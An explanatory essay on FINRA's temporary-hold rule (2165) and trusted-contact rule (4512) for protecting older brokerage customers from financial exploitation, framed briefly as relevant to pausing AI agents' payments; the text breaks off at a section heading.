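# Temporary holds and trusted contacts at brokerage firms, and what they suggest for pausing AI agents' financial actions

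## Why brokerage firms needed permission to pause a customer's instruction

In the United States, a brokerage firm (a company that holds customers' accounts and trades securities such as shares and bonds for them) may pause a payment or a trade when it reasonably believes that someone is exploiting an older or impaired customer. Regulators call this pause a temporary hold. A companion rule requires the firm to try to get the name of a trusted contact, a person chosen by the customer whom the firm may call if it becomes worried, but who has no power over the account. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's self-regulator, wrote both rules, which took effect on February 5, 2018. Before then, no FINRA rule clearly allowed a firm to stop a payment because it suspected theft, and stopping the payment might have broken several FINRA rules. Companies that build AI agents,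 AI systems that make payments or trades on a user's behalf, now face a similar decision about when to stop an instruction that looks valid and whom to ask.

### The scale of the losses

The newest national figures are in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. People reported losing $20.877 billion in 2025, 26% more than the year before. Those aged 60 and over filed about a fifth of the complaints but reported $7.748 billion in losses, 37% of the total. Their average loss was $38,500, and 12,444 of them lost more than $100,000 each.

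A year earlier, losses were $16.6 billion in total and just over $4.8 billion for older people. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-02* cited those figures when it proposed further changes to the rules in January 2026. Older people's losses therefore grew by 59% in a year, while their complaints grew by 37%, so the average victim lost roughly 16% more. Investment fraud caused the largest losses, costing people over 60 about $3.5 billion in 2025, nearly double the 2024 figure. It matters here because victims often pay with savings that they first have to withdraw from an account. The FBI describes stopping one man from cashing out $750,000 of his retirement account.

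These numbers cover internet crime through every kind of payment, and would mostly exclude cases such as a nephew emptying his aunt's account with a power of attorney. FINRA calls the true total unknown because many victims never report the crime. *Deputizing Financial Institutions to Fight Elder Abuse*, by the finance researchers Carlin, Umar and Yi, cites $21.8 billion of suspicious activity involving elder exploitation between October 2013 and August 2019, based on financial firms' reports to the US Treasury. Neither set of figures separates out losses from brokerage accounts.

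### From instruction to payment

Suppose a 78-year-old customer calls her brokerage firm and asks it to sell $60,000 of her shares and wire the proceeds to a bank account she has never used.

She has asked for two different things. The sale is a *transaction*, meaning a purchase or sale of securities inside the account. After it, the firm still holds her assets, now as cash instead of shares. The wire is a *disbursement*, meaning money or securities leaving the account. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 17-11* explains the distinction with almost the same case. As first adopted, the hold rule did not apply to a customer's order to sell shares, but it could apply to her request to pay out the proceeds. FINRA later extended the rule to transactions. Moving a whole account to another brokerage firm through the industry's automated transfer system also counts as a disbursement.

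Before a brokerage firm sends a wire, it checks that the request came from the customer or someone with authority over the account, that the cash is available, and that the payment details are complete. A request can pass all these checks and still result from exploitation. For example, a customer may request the wire herself because someone has persuaded her that her grandson is in jail or that a trading platform will double her money. The request passes, so the firm sends the wire and the receiving bank credits the recipient.

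Once money has left the account, the brokerage firm can only ask for it back. The recipient can quickly pass it to a second bank or send it abroad. FINRA's formal proposal, printed in the Federal Register's *Notice of Filing of a Proposed Rule Change To Amend Rule 4512* (2016), described such money as "difficult, if not impossible, to recover", especially once it is outside the country.

The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* describes an emergency procedure for payments inside the US. If a complaint meets the criteria, the bureau's Recovery Asset Team sends the details to a contact at the receiving bank and asks the bank to freeze the account. The freeze can stop only money that is still in the account. In March 2025 the team handled a complaint from an older person in Missouri who was buying a property. The buyer had received an email that appeared to come from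 the title company, with instructions to wire more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account. The bank froze the funds. The account's owner was the victim of a separate scam, and the scammers had told the owner to send $1 million on to Hong Kong.

In 2025 the team froze $679 million, or 58%, of the $1.164 billion at stake in 3,900 cases. In the 642 cases with victims aged 60 and over, it froze about half the money, $32.9 million of $65.4 million. That $65.4 million was less than 1% of what older people reported losing that year, and the frozen part was about 0.4%. These small shares suggest that the emergency route is rarely started, though the 0.4% isn't a recovery rate, because some victims get money back through their own bank.

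Delay is probably a large part of the reason. The FBI tells victims to contact their bank immediately, but a person under a fraudster's influence may not know there is anything to report. When agents contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, 78% did not know it was a scam. For such people, the only useful time to intervene is before the wire goes out, and often only the firm holding the money can do it.

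### Who supervises the firm

FINRA is a private body, but its rules bind its member brokerage firms, and it can discipline firms that break them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency responsible for the securities markets, must approve a rule like this one before FINRA can adopt it. FINRA published a first draft in *Regulatory Notice 15-37* in October 2015 and received 40 comment letters. It filed a revised version with the SEC a year later. The SEC invited comments again and approved the rule in February 2017.

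FINRA regulates only brokerage firms. Investment advisers, who manage clients' money for a fee, answer to the SEC or to the states. Carlin and colleagues estimate that about 85% of adviser representatives are also registered as brokers.

States have their own securities regulators, which enforce state law against both kinds of firm. These regulators belong to the North American Securities Administrators Association (NASAA), whose 67 members also include regulators from Canada and Mexico. A few states already had hold laws when NASAA adopted a model act on exploitation in 2016. Many states have since used the act as a template for their own hold laws.

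Adult protective services are state or county agencies that investigate the abuse and exploitation of vulnerable adults. Their work covers a person's health and safety as well as money. Some states require brokerage firms to report suspected exploitation to them.

### What held a suspicious firm back

FINRA opened a telephone helpline for older investors in April 2015 and had taken more than 2,500 calls by December. FINRA said the helpline had drawn its attention to a gap in its rules, which, it wrote, "do not explicitly permit" a firm to hold a disbursement when it suspects exploitation, or to contact someone who is not an account holder.

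The word "explicitly" matters because FINRA understood that some firms might already be placing holds under state law or their own policies. But any firm that did so had to consider three FINRA rules. Rule 2150 forbids improper use of customers' money and securities, and withholding a customer's cash against her instructions could look like improper use. Rule 11870 requires firms to complete account transfers promptly. Rule 2010 requires "commercial honor", a standard broad enough to cover most kinds of mistreatment.

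These rules guard against a conflict of interest. Brokerage firms earn money from the accounts they hold, so they have a reason to dislike withdrawals. FINRA has a separate rule against interfering with account transfers during employment disputes, which can arise when a broker leaves for a competitor and customers want to follow. If a firm could stop any transfer by saying it was worried about the customer, it could use that as an excuse to keep the account.

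Holds also interfere with the customer's right to her own property. The SEC Office of the Investor Advocate's *Comment Letter from the Investor Advocate* (2016) supported holds but acknowledged that they run "contrary to the explicit instructions of a customer", and argued that the new power needed limits for that reason. A commenter named Ros went further and called a rule for everyone aged 65 and over an unreasonable intrusion into the affairs of competent adults. FINRA replied in the Federal Register notice that a firm could act only on a reasonable belief of exploitation, and only against the particular disbursement it suspected. Those limits narrow the power, but they do less for a competent 70-year-old who has to wait for her money because her firm guessed wrong.

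Calling a relative raised a further difficulty, because a firm that phones a customer's daughter about a strange withdrawal is disclosing private financial information to an outsider. The SEC's privacy rule, Regulation S-P, has exceptions for disclosures that the customer has agreed to and for those that protect against fraud, and the SEC relied on these when it approved the trusted contact rule. Carlin and colleagues may therefore overstate the legal obstacle when they write that strict privacy laws impeded such calls. FINRA said only that firms had privacy concerns and might be unsure how to proceed. Such uncertainty can deter a firm from calling about as effectively as a prohibition, particularly when the relative may be the one taking the money.

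A customer or her heirs might sue a firm for making a payment despite signs of exploitation, but she might also sue if the firm refused a payment that turned out to be the deposit on a house and she lost the purchase. FINRA conceded that firms might already face both risks, without any rule to support their choice.

The industry had been saying much the same in public. *Senate Special Committee on Aging Hearing on Senior Investor Protection* (2015), a summary by the securities firms' trade association, SIFMA, reports that several witnesses asked Congress for a way to share records with government agencies without legal consequences and for the power to hold suspect transactions. Later that week, Koco (2015) reported in *Advisors Urged To Recognize ‘Red Flags’ Of Senior Exploitation* that Rick Fleming, the SEC's first Investor Advocate, had said in a speech that financial professionals often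 feel limited in their ability to protect clients.

Firms already had to report suspicious activity to the Treasury if it involved at least $5,000. But a report only gives investigators information and doesn't stop the wire transfer. Carlin and colleagues conclude that reporting did little to limit losses, because the money was often hard to recover while an investigation ran. They base this on a Vermont securities official's remarks rather than a measurement. They also cite a figure that is consistent with that conclusion, which is that about 80% of the elder exploitation cases in these reports involved an actual financial loss.

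One commenter on the 2015 draft, Pisenti, proposed a government hotline instead. Firms would report their suspicions to the hotline, whose staff would handle the situation and guide any delay. FINRA preferred to let the firm act first. It argued in the Federal Register notice that exploitation can happen suddenly and that the damage may be irreversible unless somebody acts before the money leaves.

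### What the permission consists of

FINRA's solution was a *safe harbor*, which protects a firm from charges under specific rules if it meets certain conditions. Suppose a firm holds a customer's $30,000 withdrawal for a week, follows the required steps, and then finds that the payment was genuine. If the customer complains, FINRA will not charge the firm with misusing her money under Rule 2150, or with breaking Rules 2010 or 11870.

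The protection is narrower than its name suggests, because it covers only those three FINRA rules. It does not bar the customer from suing, although the firm could cite the rule in its defense. It also does not keep a complaint that firms must report off an individual broker's regulatory record, so a broker who raised a concern might still have to explain the complaint.

The main condition for placing a hold is *reasonable belief*, a level of suspicion that requires less than actual knowledge. For example, a customer who has never sent money abroad might ask to wire $20,000 in "fees" to collect a foreign lottery prize. The firm doesn't know that the lottery is fake, but it knows that foreign lotteries are a common fraud and that the request is out of character. If she also can't explain the payment, the firm's belief that she is being defrauded is reasonable. Her age and the size of the wire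 would probably not be enough by themselves.

Ros found this standard vague, while another commenter, Cowan, thought it might be too high and suggested "substantial suspicion". FINRA kept its wording, explaining that firms already applied the same standard under other FINRA rules and that the state laws and NASAA's model act used it too. It offered some warning signs, such as a customer's unusual fear of, or deference to, another person, and suggested that firms draw up their own lists. Two firms could therefore reach different decisions about the same request and both comply with the rule.

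## FINRA Rule 2165: how a temporary hold works

A brokerage firm can place a temporary hold under Rule 2165 only if the customer is someone the rule protects and the firm reasonably believes that somebody is exploiting that customer financially. The current text, FINRA's *2165. Financial Exploitation of Specified Adults*, defines both conditions and specifies who at the firm may decide on a hold, whom the firm must tell, and how long the hold can last.

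### Who the rule protects, and from what

The rule covers customers FINRA calls *specified adults*, meaning anyone aged 65 or over and any younger adult who the firm reasonably believes has a mental or physical impairment that leaves them unable to protect their own interests. The firm doesn't need a medical diagnosis and may rely on what its staff have seen in their dealings with the customer. But it can't ignore contrary evidence, such as a court order, according to FINRA's *SEC Approves Rules Relating to Financial Exploitation of Seniors*, the 2017 notice that announced the rule. The rule doesn't cover a healthy 50-year-old, even one who is obviously being scammed.

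The rule defines financial exploitation broadly. It includes "the wrongful or unauthorized taking, withholding, appropriation, or use" of the customer's money or securities, which covers theft. It also includes gaining control of the customer's property "through deception, intimidation or undue influence", or converting it, which means treating it as one's own. Undue influence is pressure strong enough to override a person's judgment, such as a caregiver might exert on a housebound man who fears losing her help.

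A person can commit exploitation while acting under "a power of attorney, guardianship, or any other authority". A power of attorney is a document that authorizes one person to act for another, and a firm would normally obey the holder's instructions as if they came from the customer. Because the definition includes these cases, the firm can accept that the document is genuine and still suspect that the payment is exploitative.

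The firm may place a hold if it reasonably believes that exploitation has happened, is happening, has been attempted or will be attempted, so it doesn't have to wait for a loss.

### Placing the hold

In another version of the earlier example, the 78-year-old customer with $60,000 of shares has a nephew who holds her power of attorney. On a Monday, he asks the firm to sell the shares and wire the proceeds to an account in his own name. He says the money is for her care, but her broker knows she lives at home without paid help. She doesn't know about the sale when the broker phones her.

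Only someone in a supervisory, compliance or legal role may place a hold, and the firm's written procedures must list the job titles of those people. FINRA wanted the decision to go to someone with enough authority. The requirement also takes the decision away from the broker, who deals with the family every month and may lose the account.

Some firms deal with customers but leave the assets with another company, called a clearing firm. If the firm that knows the customer suspects exploitation, it can direct the clearing firm to place a hold.

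FINRA encourages firms to try to resolve the matter with the customer first, unless that might cause her further harm. If the firm does place a hold, it must notify the trusted contact and everyone authorized to transact business on the account within two business days, by Wednesday in this case, and give its reason. The firm must therefore notify the aunt and her daughter, whom she named as her trusted contact. The nephew is also authorized on the account, but the firm can leave him out because it reasonably believes that he is exploiting her. It could leave out the daughter too if it suspected her.

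FINRA allows the firm to withhold notice from the daughter while it investigates her, if it reasonably suspects her. This guidance comes from questions and answers first issued in 2020 and reposted in November 2026. If the investigation clears her, the firm should then notify her.

The notice requirement is fairly easy to meet. A letter, email or voicemail is enough, even if nobody replies by the deadline. The firm can also skip anyone who is unavailable, and FINRA treats a trusted contact as unavailable if the customer never named one, the firm can't reach them, or they refuse the role. If a customer has named no trusted contact and shares her account with no one, she may be the only person told about the hold.

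The firm must also start an internal review immediately. In the nephew's case, staff might compare the request with past withdrawals, check when the aunt signed the power of attorney, and ask him for bills from the care provider. The Financial Services Institute, a trade association, asked for more guidance. It argued that firms can easily search their own records but worry that interviewing witnesses could spoil a criminal investigation. FINRA replied that the right review depends on the facts and left it to the firm's discretion.

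Throughout, the firm must keep records of:

- the request and the hold that followed
- the finding of reasonable belief
- the name and title of the person who authorized the hold
- the notices it gave
- the internal review
- the reasons for any extension, including contacts with a state agency or court

FINRA can ask to see all of this. A firm that relies on the rule must also have written procedures for spotting, escalating and reporting exploitation, train its staff, and document the training. It needs to do this before its first hold, because it can't safely improvise procedures once a suspicious wire request arrives.

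### The clock

The rule counts in business days. At five to the week, and ignoring public holidays, the limits work out as follows.

| Total length of hold | Calendar time | What the firm needs |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 15 business days | About 3 weeks | Reasonable belief, notice, and an immediate review |
| Up to 25 business days | About 5 weeks | A review that supports the belief |
| Up to 55 business days | About 11 weeks | A review that supports the belief, and a report to a state regulator, agency or court |

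These are maximum periods. If the nephew produces genuine invoices and the aunt, speaking privately, remembers agreeing to pay them, the firm no longer has a reasonable belief that she is being exploited, so it can and should lift the hold the same afternoon.

Now suppose the explanation isn't convincing. The first 15 business days have run out by the Monday three weeks after the request. The firm can add ten more only if its review supports its belief that the nephew is exploiting his aunt. If the staff have found nothing to support that belief, the hold expires, even if the review is unfinished.

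The firm can hold the money on its own judgment for up to five weeks after the request. To continue, it must have reported its belief to an outside authority, and the review must still support that belief. In the SEC's *Notice of Filing of a Proposed Rule Change To Amend Rule 2165* (2021), which set out FINRA's case for the current limits, FINRA confirmed that local adult protective services and local police count as agencies for this purpose. The firm doesn't need the agency's agreement to hold the money for another 30 business days while the agency looks into the case.

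Eleven weeks after the request, that period ends too, and so does the firm's protection under the rule. The rule doesn't order the firm to send the money then, or at either earlier expiry. But if the firm keeps refusing a valid instruction, it is again exposed to the ordinary rules against misusing customers' funds, so in most cases it would have to pay or find another legal ground for refusing. By then the aunt may have revoked the power of attorney, which would leave the nephew with no authority to give the instruction. If she hasn't, and no agency or court has stepped in, he may get the wire.

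One brokerage firm, Commonwealth, asked for a further remedy for cases still unresolved when the hold period ends. FINRA answered that a firm might in some circumstances keep a hold in place longer if the delay was beyond its control, but the safe harbor would not cover the extra time.

A state regulator, agency or court can also end or extend the hold at any stage. FINRA accepts an informal request from an agency, as long as the firm keeps a record of it. The rule does not limit the length of these extensions. A firm can impose a hold of at most 55 business days by itself, but a county caseworker who needs more time can ask for it.

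In August 2026 FINRA proposed raising the longest hold a firm can impose on its own to 145 business days. The SEC's *Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) Rulemaking* page listed no decision on the proposal as of November 23, so the limits above still apply.

### The suspicious payment and the ordinary bills

A hold applies to a particular disbursement or transaction. While the nephew's wire is on hold, the firm must still send the aunt's mortgage and electricity payments. Otherwise, a customer who lives on her investments could be in serious trouble well before the eleven weeks are up.

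FINRA therefore tells firms to analyze each item separately and not to put a blanket hold on an account when the suspicious request involves only part of it. If the nephew asks to move the whole account to another brokerage firm, the current firm can hold the transfer but must still pay the regular bills from the account during the hold. A firm can also hold a transfer between two of its own accounts, such as one from the customer to a new friend who also has an account there.

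Some firms find it easier to restrict the whole account and then let legitimate payments through. FINRA permits this if the firm has procedures reasonably designed to let those payments through. But the safe harbor doesn't cover a firm that blocks a payment without a reasonable belief that this payment, too, involves exploitation. How much an account-wide restriction differs from a true freeze depends on how well the staff handle legitimate payments. Someone may have to review each bill before it is paid, so a firm could follow its procedures and still pay the water bill late.

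### What the safe harbor covers

For a firm that meets the rule's requirements, the safe harbor covers only the three FINRA rules mentioned earlier: 2010, 2150 and 11870.

Rule 2165 permits holds but doesn't require them, so a firm that sees signs of exploitation and sends the wire anyway hasn't broken the rule. The University of Miami's investor rights clinic asked FINRA to consider making holds mandatory, but FINRA declined. It argued in the SEC filing that discretion leads firms to use holds judiciously, and cited research by Carlin and colleagues on the benefits of giving financial institutions tools instead of requiring specific actions. A duty to hold would probably also have led to many more holds on honest requests, since firms could protect themselves by stopping anything unusual.

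Cambridge, another brokerage firm, wanted the safe harbor to block customer lawsuits over holds as well, but FINRA refused. Rule 2165 gives firms no immunity, though some state laws do. The risk of being sued seems to affect whether firms use the safe harbor. When FINRA examined firms in 2019, some that had decided against using it cited that risk.

Other FINRA rules still apply. The Financial Services Institute asked for protection under the rules on executing customers' orders and on discretionary accounts, in which a broker can trade without asking the customer each time, but FINRA didn't add either. It also left complaint reporting unchanged, since its rules don't limit a customer's right to complain about a broker. However, it promised to consider whether the broker had followed Rule 2165 when it assessed a reported complaint.

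State law can also make a firm liable for carrying out a client's instructions. InvestmentNews' *Court revives elder abuse case against Morgan Stanley over aging client’s trades* (2026) describes a California case over options trading by a 93-year-old client with a fortune of about $19 million. His family says the trading should have stopped. The appeals court revived claims of elder abuse and breach of fiduciary duty, the duty to put a client's interests first. It ruled that a profitable account doesn't protect a firm from liability if its adviser knew that the client's cognitive health was declining. Nobody had placed a hold, and the court hasn't found Morgan Stanley liable. But the case shows that following a client's instructions isn't a complete defense, and Rule 2165 doesn't affect such claims.

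### The 2022 changes

When the rule took effect in February 2018, it covered only disbursements and limited holds to 25 business days. Effective March 17, 2022, FINRA extended the rule to transactions and raised the limit to 55 business days.

Supporters of covering transactions argued that stopping the wire can come too late to prevent all the harm. If the aunt bought her shares for $10,000 and the firm sells them for $60,000, she has a taxable gain of $50,000. Holding the wire keeps the cash in her account, but it doesn't cancel the tax bill or give her back the shares. Edward Jones, a large brokerage firm, gave FINRA other examples. Selling a variable annuity, an investment sold by insurers, can trigger surrender charges (fees for cashing in early). A customer might give up a bond that pays more than any she could buy today. An exploiter with control of the account could also put the proceeds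 into something very risky without withdrawing any money.

NASAA, the state regulators' association, wanted firms to treat a disbursement hold as the default. A firm would hold a trade only if a disbursement hold couldn't protect the customer, and it would have to document why. FINRA rejected this in the SEC filing because having to weigh the consequences of acting at each stage would add complexity and uncertainty to an already difficult decision.

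A mistaken hold can also cost the customer money. If the firm delays a legitimate sale for three weeks and the shares fall by 10%, the customer gets $54,000 instead of $60,000. FINRA acknowledged that the effect of a mistaken transaction hold depends mainly on how the price moves during the hold. NASAA supported having firms adopt policies for dealing with such harm, but the rule doesn't require these policies or make the firm pay the difference.

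NASAA also pointed out that a delay might conflict with best execution, a firm's duty to seek the most favorable terms reasonably available for a customer's order. FINRA responded by citing a reminder in an SEC staff bulletin that firms don't have to accept an order if they consider the legal or compliance risks unacceptable. This only partly answers NASAA's point. The bulletin was about the risks of trading low-priced securities through pooled accounts, and a customer whose order is refused can take it elsewhere, which may not be possible if the firm holds it for weeks.

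FINRA extended the time limit because investigations could outlast the old one. The National Adult Protective Services Association, which represents the agencies that investigate these cases, reported that the average investigation took 52.6 days. If those are calendar days, the old limit of 25 business days (35 calendar days) would expire well before an average investigation ended, while the new one (77 calendar days) would leave more than three weeks to spare. The average covered all kinds of reported mistreatment, and the association noted that financial cases are often more complicated. Just over half of the firms that had placed holds also said they had failed to resolve a matter in time.

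NASAA opposed the extension. It argued that 25 business days gave firms time to investigate, that a state agency or court could already extend a hold if a case needed longer, and that lengthy delays could cause customers unintended hardship. Both sides accepted that some investigations take more than five weeks, but they disagreed about who should have to act when they do. The money used to become available unless an authority asked for more time, but under the new rule the firm can keep holding it once it has sent a report, even if nobody at the agency has reviewed it.

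Edward Jones told FINRA that it preferred the new arrangement because some agencies lack the staff to review cases quickly but hesitate to request an extension until they have decided whether exploitation exists. That is a good argument for allowing more time when exploitation is real, but it is also a reason to worry about customers whom the firm has wrongly suspected, because their cases face the same delays.

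### Autonomy, and the firm's interest in keeping the account

The basic objection to Rule 2165 is that adults are entitled to spend their own money, even unwisely. A 70-year-old who wants to lend $40,000 to a son with a bad record of repaying loans may be making a mistake, but that alone doesn't justify a hold.

A bad decision can be hard to tell apart from exploitation. FINRA tells firms to weigh a customer's objection against the other information they have, but not to treat it as decisive. Fraud works by convincing the victim, so a deceived customer will often insist on the payment as firmly as a customer who is right. Firms told FINRA that holds commonly ran long because the customer didn't believe anyone was exploiting them. But the same reasoning puts a competent customer in an awkward position, because her insistence that nothing is wrong becomes weaker evidence as she repeats it.

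*Edward Jones backs senior protection rules after $3 million account freeze* (Cohen, 2026) describes one customer's experience of a hold, first reported by The Dallas Morning News. Larry Williams, an 86-year-old former IBM salesman in Dallas, wanted to withdraw money to help relatives in difficulty, pay the tax authorities $10,000, cover his monthly bills and set some aside for emergencies. Edward Jones asked him for seven documents. He produced six, and the firm locked him out of his $3 million account under Rule 2165. Williams believed that staff had assumed he had dementia because of his age and had decided that "they need to take control of me".

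The firm declined to discuss his case, so its grounds for suspicion aren't public, though they may have been good. Its director of senior client protection, Mike Duff, told Cohen that age is a factor but wouldn't be the only one, and mentioned other warning signs, such as a new person who takes over the conversation in a meeting. Still, if the account is accurate, the lockout is hard to reconcile with FINRA's guidance. A firm should let a tax payment and monthly bills through unless it has specific reasons to suspect them.

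Another worry is that a firm will use a hold to keep an account from leaving. The University of Pittsburgh's securities arbitration clinic, which represents investors, opposed the rule itself because it believed firms could misuse holds for their own financial benefit. It also feared that longer holds would make misuse more likely and leave customers without money for living expenses. Williams did leave Edward Jones after two decades and began moving his money to Merrill Lynch. One case proves little, but it suggests that a firm that holds a competent customer's money may lose the account as a result.

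In reply, FINRA relies on the limits and procedures already described, and it has added two warnings. It has said it would discipline a firm that held a disbursement simply to stop a customer from moving to a competitor. In 2017, it also warned that it would closely examine any firm that placed an "outsized number" of holds for its size and business.

FINRA also pointed out that by 2021, neither it nor the commenters could find a reported customer complaint about a hold under the rule, and neither it nor the states had disciplined anyone for misusing one. NASAA, which opposed the longer limit, agreed that no one had been disciplined. This is some evidence that gross abuse was rare. It's weaker evidence that mistakes were rare, because firms only have to report complaints that meet certain criteria, and an annoyed customer may move her money elsewhere once the hold ends instead of complaining.

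Most of these safeguards operate inside the firm whose judgment is in question. The rule gives the customer no outside appeal, although she can complain to FINRA or ask a state agency or court to end the hold. It also doesn't require the firm to tell any authority during the first 25 business days. PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors, asked FINRA to require a report to adult protective services and the state regulator within seven business days. NASAA also wanted outside authorities involved during the first 15 business days. FINRA left this to state law, and some states do require a report. FINRA's refusal to require an early report is probably the weakest part of its answer. Such a report would have addressed much of the objection, because a firm that wanted to hold on to a departing customer's money would soon have had to explain itself to a regulator.

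### Why cognitive decline alone isn't enough

An 82-year-old man might repeat himself on the phone, forget last week's conversation, and then order his broker to put most of his savings into one small mining company. As far as anyone can tell, nobody is pressuring him and nobody else will gain. Rule 2165 doesn't cover a hold on this order because, although his age makes him a specified adult, there is no exploitation.

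Several commenters, including Wells Fargo and the National Adult Protective Services Association, wanted FINRA to close this gap. They had a reasonable case. Even without an exploiter, the man could lose as much as any fraud victim, and he may be no better able to protect himself.

FINRA declined to allow holds based on diminished capacity alone, first in its 2020 review and again in 2021. Some of those it consulted doubted that brokerage firms are well placed to tell whether a customer is losing capacity when there is no sign of exploitation. NASAA, PIABA and law school clinics at Cornell and Pittsburgh argued that the change would give firms too much discretion or interfere unfairly with customers' autonomy. FINRA accepted these concerns and concluded in its SEC filing that the drawbacks of such a standard outweighed its potential benefits, partly because it could interfere with investors'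 informed choices.

I think the distinction also suits how a hold works. A firm can investigate suspected exploitation in a few weeks, for example by checking who owns the receiving account or whether the care home exists. Whether a customer has dementia is a medical question, and the answer is unlikely to have changed by week eleven of a hold. A temporary hold would therefore either expire with the problem unsolved or become a way of managing a person's money without the court hearing that a guardianship normally requires.

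Firms have other options. FINRA reported that firms call the trusted contact, suggest that the customer see a medical professional, supervise the account more closely, or report the matter to adult protective services. Some have customer agreements that let them hold payments or trades when they suspect cognitive decline, but Rule 2165's safe harbor doesn't cover these contractual holds.

The California claims against Morgan Stanley fall into this gap. A firm worried about a similar claim might refuse risky trades, since it doesn't have to accept every order. Refusing a withdrawal is harder to justify, because the money belongs to the customer.

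## FINRA Rule 4512: the trusted contact, and whether naming one helps

Rule 4512 exists so that a firm worried about a payment can phone somebody who knows the customer before deciding whether to hold the money. A call is much milder than a hold because it doesn't delay the payment by itself. The rule applies to nearly every individual customer, whatever their age.

### What the firm must ask for

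Most of Rule 4512 lists routine facts that a brokerage firm must keep on file for each account, such as the customer's name and address and the broker responsible. Since February 2018, the list in FINRA's *4512. Customer Account Information* has also included the name and contact details of a trusted contact, who must be at least 18. Institutional accounts are exempt. These mainly belong to banks, insurers, funds and investment advisers, but they also include the accounts of any person with total assets of $50 million or more, so a firm has no duty to ask an elderly customer with that much wealth for a trusted contact.

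For everyone else, the firm must make "reasonable efforts" to get a name, and FINRA said in 2017 that asking the customer would ordinarily be enough. If she leaves the line blank, the firm can still open the account and keep it open. The SEC, FINRA and the state regulators repeat in NASAA's *Why You Should Consider Adding a Trusted Contact to Your Account* (2025) that customers don't have to name anyone.

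A firm must ask for a trusted contact when it opens a new account. For accounts that already existed in 2018, it could wait until it next updated the customer's information, so some customers might have gone years before being asked. SEC rules require firms to update many customer records periodically, and the firm must then try to get a contact or update the existing one. For accounts outside those SEC rules, FINRA says only that firms should consider asking from time to time, or when the customer's situation seems to have changed.

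The firm must also explain in writing what it may discuss with the contact. It must do this even for a customer who names nobody, partly because the explanation may help her decide whether to name someone.

FINRA suggests collecting the trusted contact's postal address, phone number and email address. The firm may tell the contact about the role but doesn't have to. If the customer hasn't mentioned it either, a daughter may first learn that she is her mother's trusted contact when a stranger calls to ask about her mother's money, and a scam call might begin the same way.

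### What the firm may tell the contact

The rule lets a firm call the trusted contact and disclose account information to address possible financial exploitation or to give the notice that Rule 2165 requires after a hold. The firm can do the same to confirm the customer's current contact details or health, or to find out whether she has a guardian, executor, trustee or someone with a power of attorney.

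Firms often call trusted contacts for reasons unrelated to crime. In a December 2022 notice, FINRA gave the examples of a customer who has moved without updating her details, gone on a long trip or had to leave home after a natural disaster. A firm may also call if it suspects dementia but can't place a hold under Rule 2165 because it sees no sign of exploitation.

The exceptions for consent and fraud prevention in Regulation S-P, the SEC's privacy rule, allow a firm to call a customer's trusted contact. Consent is the most natural basis when the customer named the contact after receiving the firm's written explanation.

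The fraud exception applies even if the customer hasn't named a trusted contact. Some firms' customer agreements let them call a family member, or another person "reasonably associated" with the customer, if they suspect exploitation and have no trusted contact on file. FINRA noted in January 2026 that some state laws, such as those in Alabama and Arkansas, contain similar provisions.

The trusted contact is easier to defend than the hold on grounds of autonomy. The customer picks the person, usually when nobody is pressing her for money, and she can refuse to pick anyone. But she has less control afterwards. If the firm places a hold, it normally has to tell the contact why, even if the customer would rather keep the matter private. Suppose a competent 70-year-old has named her daughter as her trusted contact. If she tries to lend money to her son, and the firm wrongly suspects exploitation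 and places a hold, her daughter will normally hear about the loan.

### How a contact differs from a power of attorney

A trusted contact can't trade in the account, withdraw money from it or make decisions about it. Naming someone doesn't make that person a guardian, trustee or executor, as NASAA stressed in a 2021 publicity campaign with the SEC and FINRA.

Suppose a customer has asked for a $60,000 wire, and her daughter phones the firm and says not to send it. If the daughter is only the trusted contact, her call gives the firm information, and FINRA lets the firm decide how far to rely on it. FINRA also says that a contact's objection to a hold should carry some weight without being decisive. If the daughter holds a power of attorney that covers the account, her call is an instruction. She could normally cancel the wire herself, and she could also order one.

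Being a trusted contact gives a person no authority over the account, which limits both the good and the harm they can do. A daughter with a power of attorney can stop a theft or, if she is dishonest, commit one by signing a form. A dishonest contact would need the customer's cooperation, a stolen password or some separate authority. The same person can fill both roles, but her power over the account then comes entirely from the power of attorney.

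During FINRA's 2019–20 review, firms and others reported that some customers wrongly believed a trusted contact would gain authority over the account. Customers who believed this would have a sensible reason not to name one. A 2026 proposal would let firms use the more familiar term "emergency contact", partly because of this misunderstanding.

### How many customers have named one

The two main sources on adoption differ considerably. In early 2020, two years after the rule took effect, FINRA surveyed its member firms, and 238 responded. Most of those said that 25% or less of their customers had provided a trusted contact.

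In 2024, the FINRA Foundation, FINRA's investor education charity, surveyed 2,861 people with investments outside their retirement accounts (Lin, Bumcrot and colleagues, 2025, *Investors in the United States*). Of these, 42% said they had authorized a trusted contact for at least one investment account, up from 36% in 2018 and 38% in 2021. Another 53% said they hadn't, and the rest didn't know.

The 25% and 42% figures measure different things, so they don't establish a rise. FINRA's survey counted firms, so a firm with a few hundred customers had the same weight as one with millions, and most of the respondents that gave their size were small. The Foundation counted people and asked about *any* of their accounts. An investor with accounts at three firms who has named her brother at one of them would answer yes, but the other two would have no contact for her. The same thing can happen within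 a single firm, since FINRA has found that some customers name a contact on one account and overlook the others.

The investors' answers also depend on memory. The 2018 figure looks high given that the rule had only just begun to apply and firms could still put off asking existing customers. Some firms may have collected trusted contacts' names earlier, but some respondents were probably thinking of someone else, such as the beneficiary who will inherit the account or a relative with a power of attorney.

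Among investors without a trusted contact, 81% didn't recall being asked for one and 10% did. Some of the 81% must have skipped a box on an online form and forgotten about it, but others may never have been asked. About half of the whole sample had been investing for at least ten years, so many could have accounts older than the rule. FINRA also found that some firms made no reasonable attempt to get contacts or didn't give customers the written explanation, according to JD Supra's *Updated FINRA Guidance Concerning the Protection of Senior Investors*, a law firm's summary of FINRA's 2026 oversight report.

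The trend within the investor surveys is easier to trust than the comparison with firms, because confusion about the term should affect each round in roughly the same way. That trend is slow growth of six percentage points in six years.

Adoption could probably rise. Of the investors without a contact, 49% said they would be willing to name one, 28% said they wouldn't, and 22% didn't know. The willing group makes up about 26% of all the investors surveyed, so adoption would reach 68% if they all named a contact. The real gain would surely be smaller, because saying yes in a survey takes less effort than filling in a form.

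### Which ways of asking work

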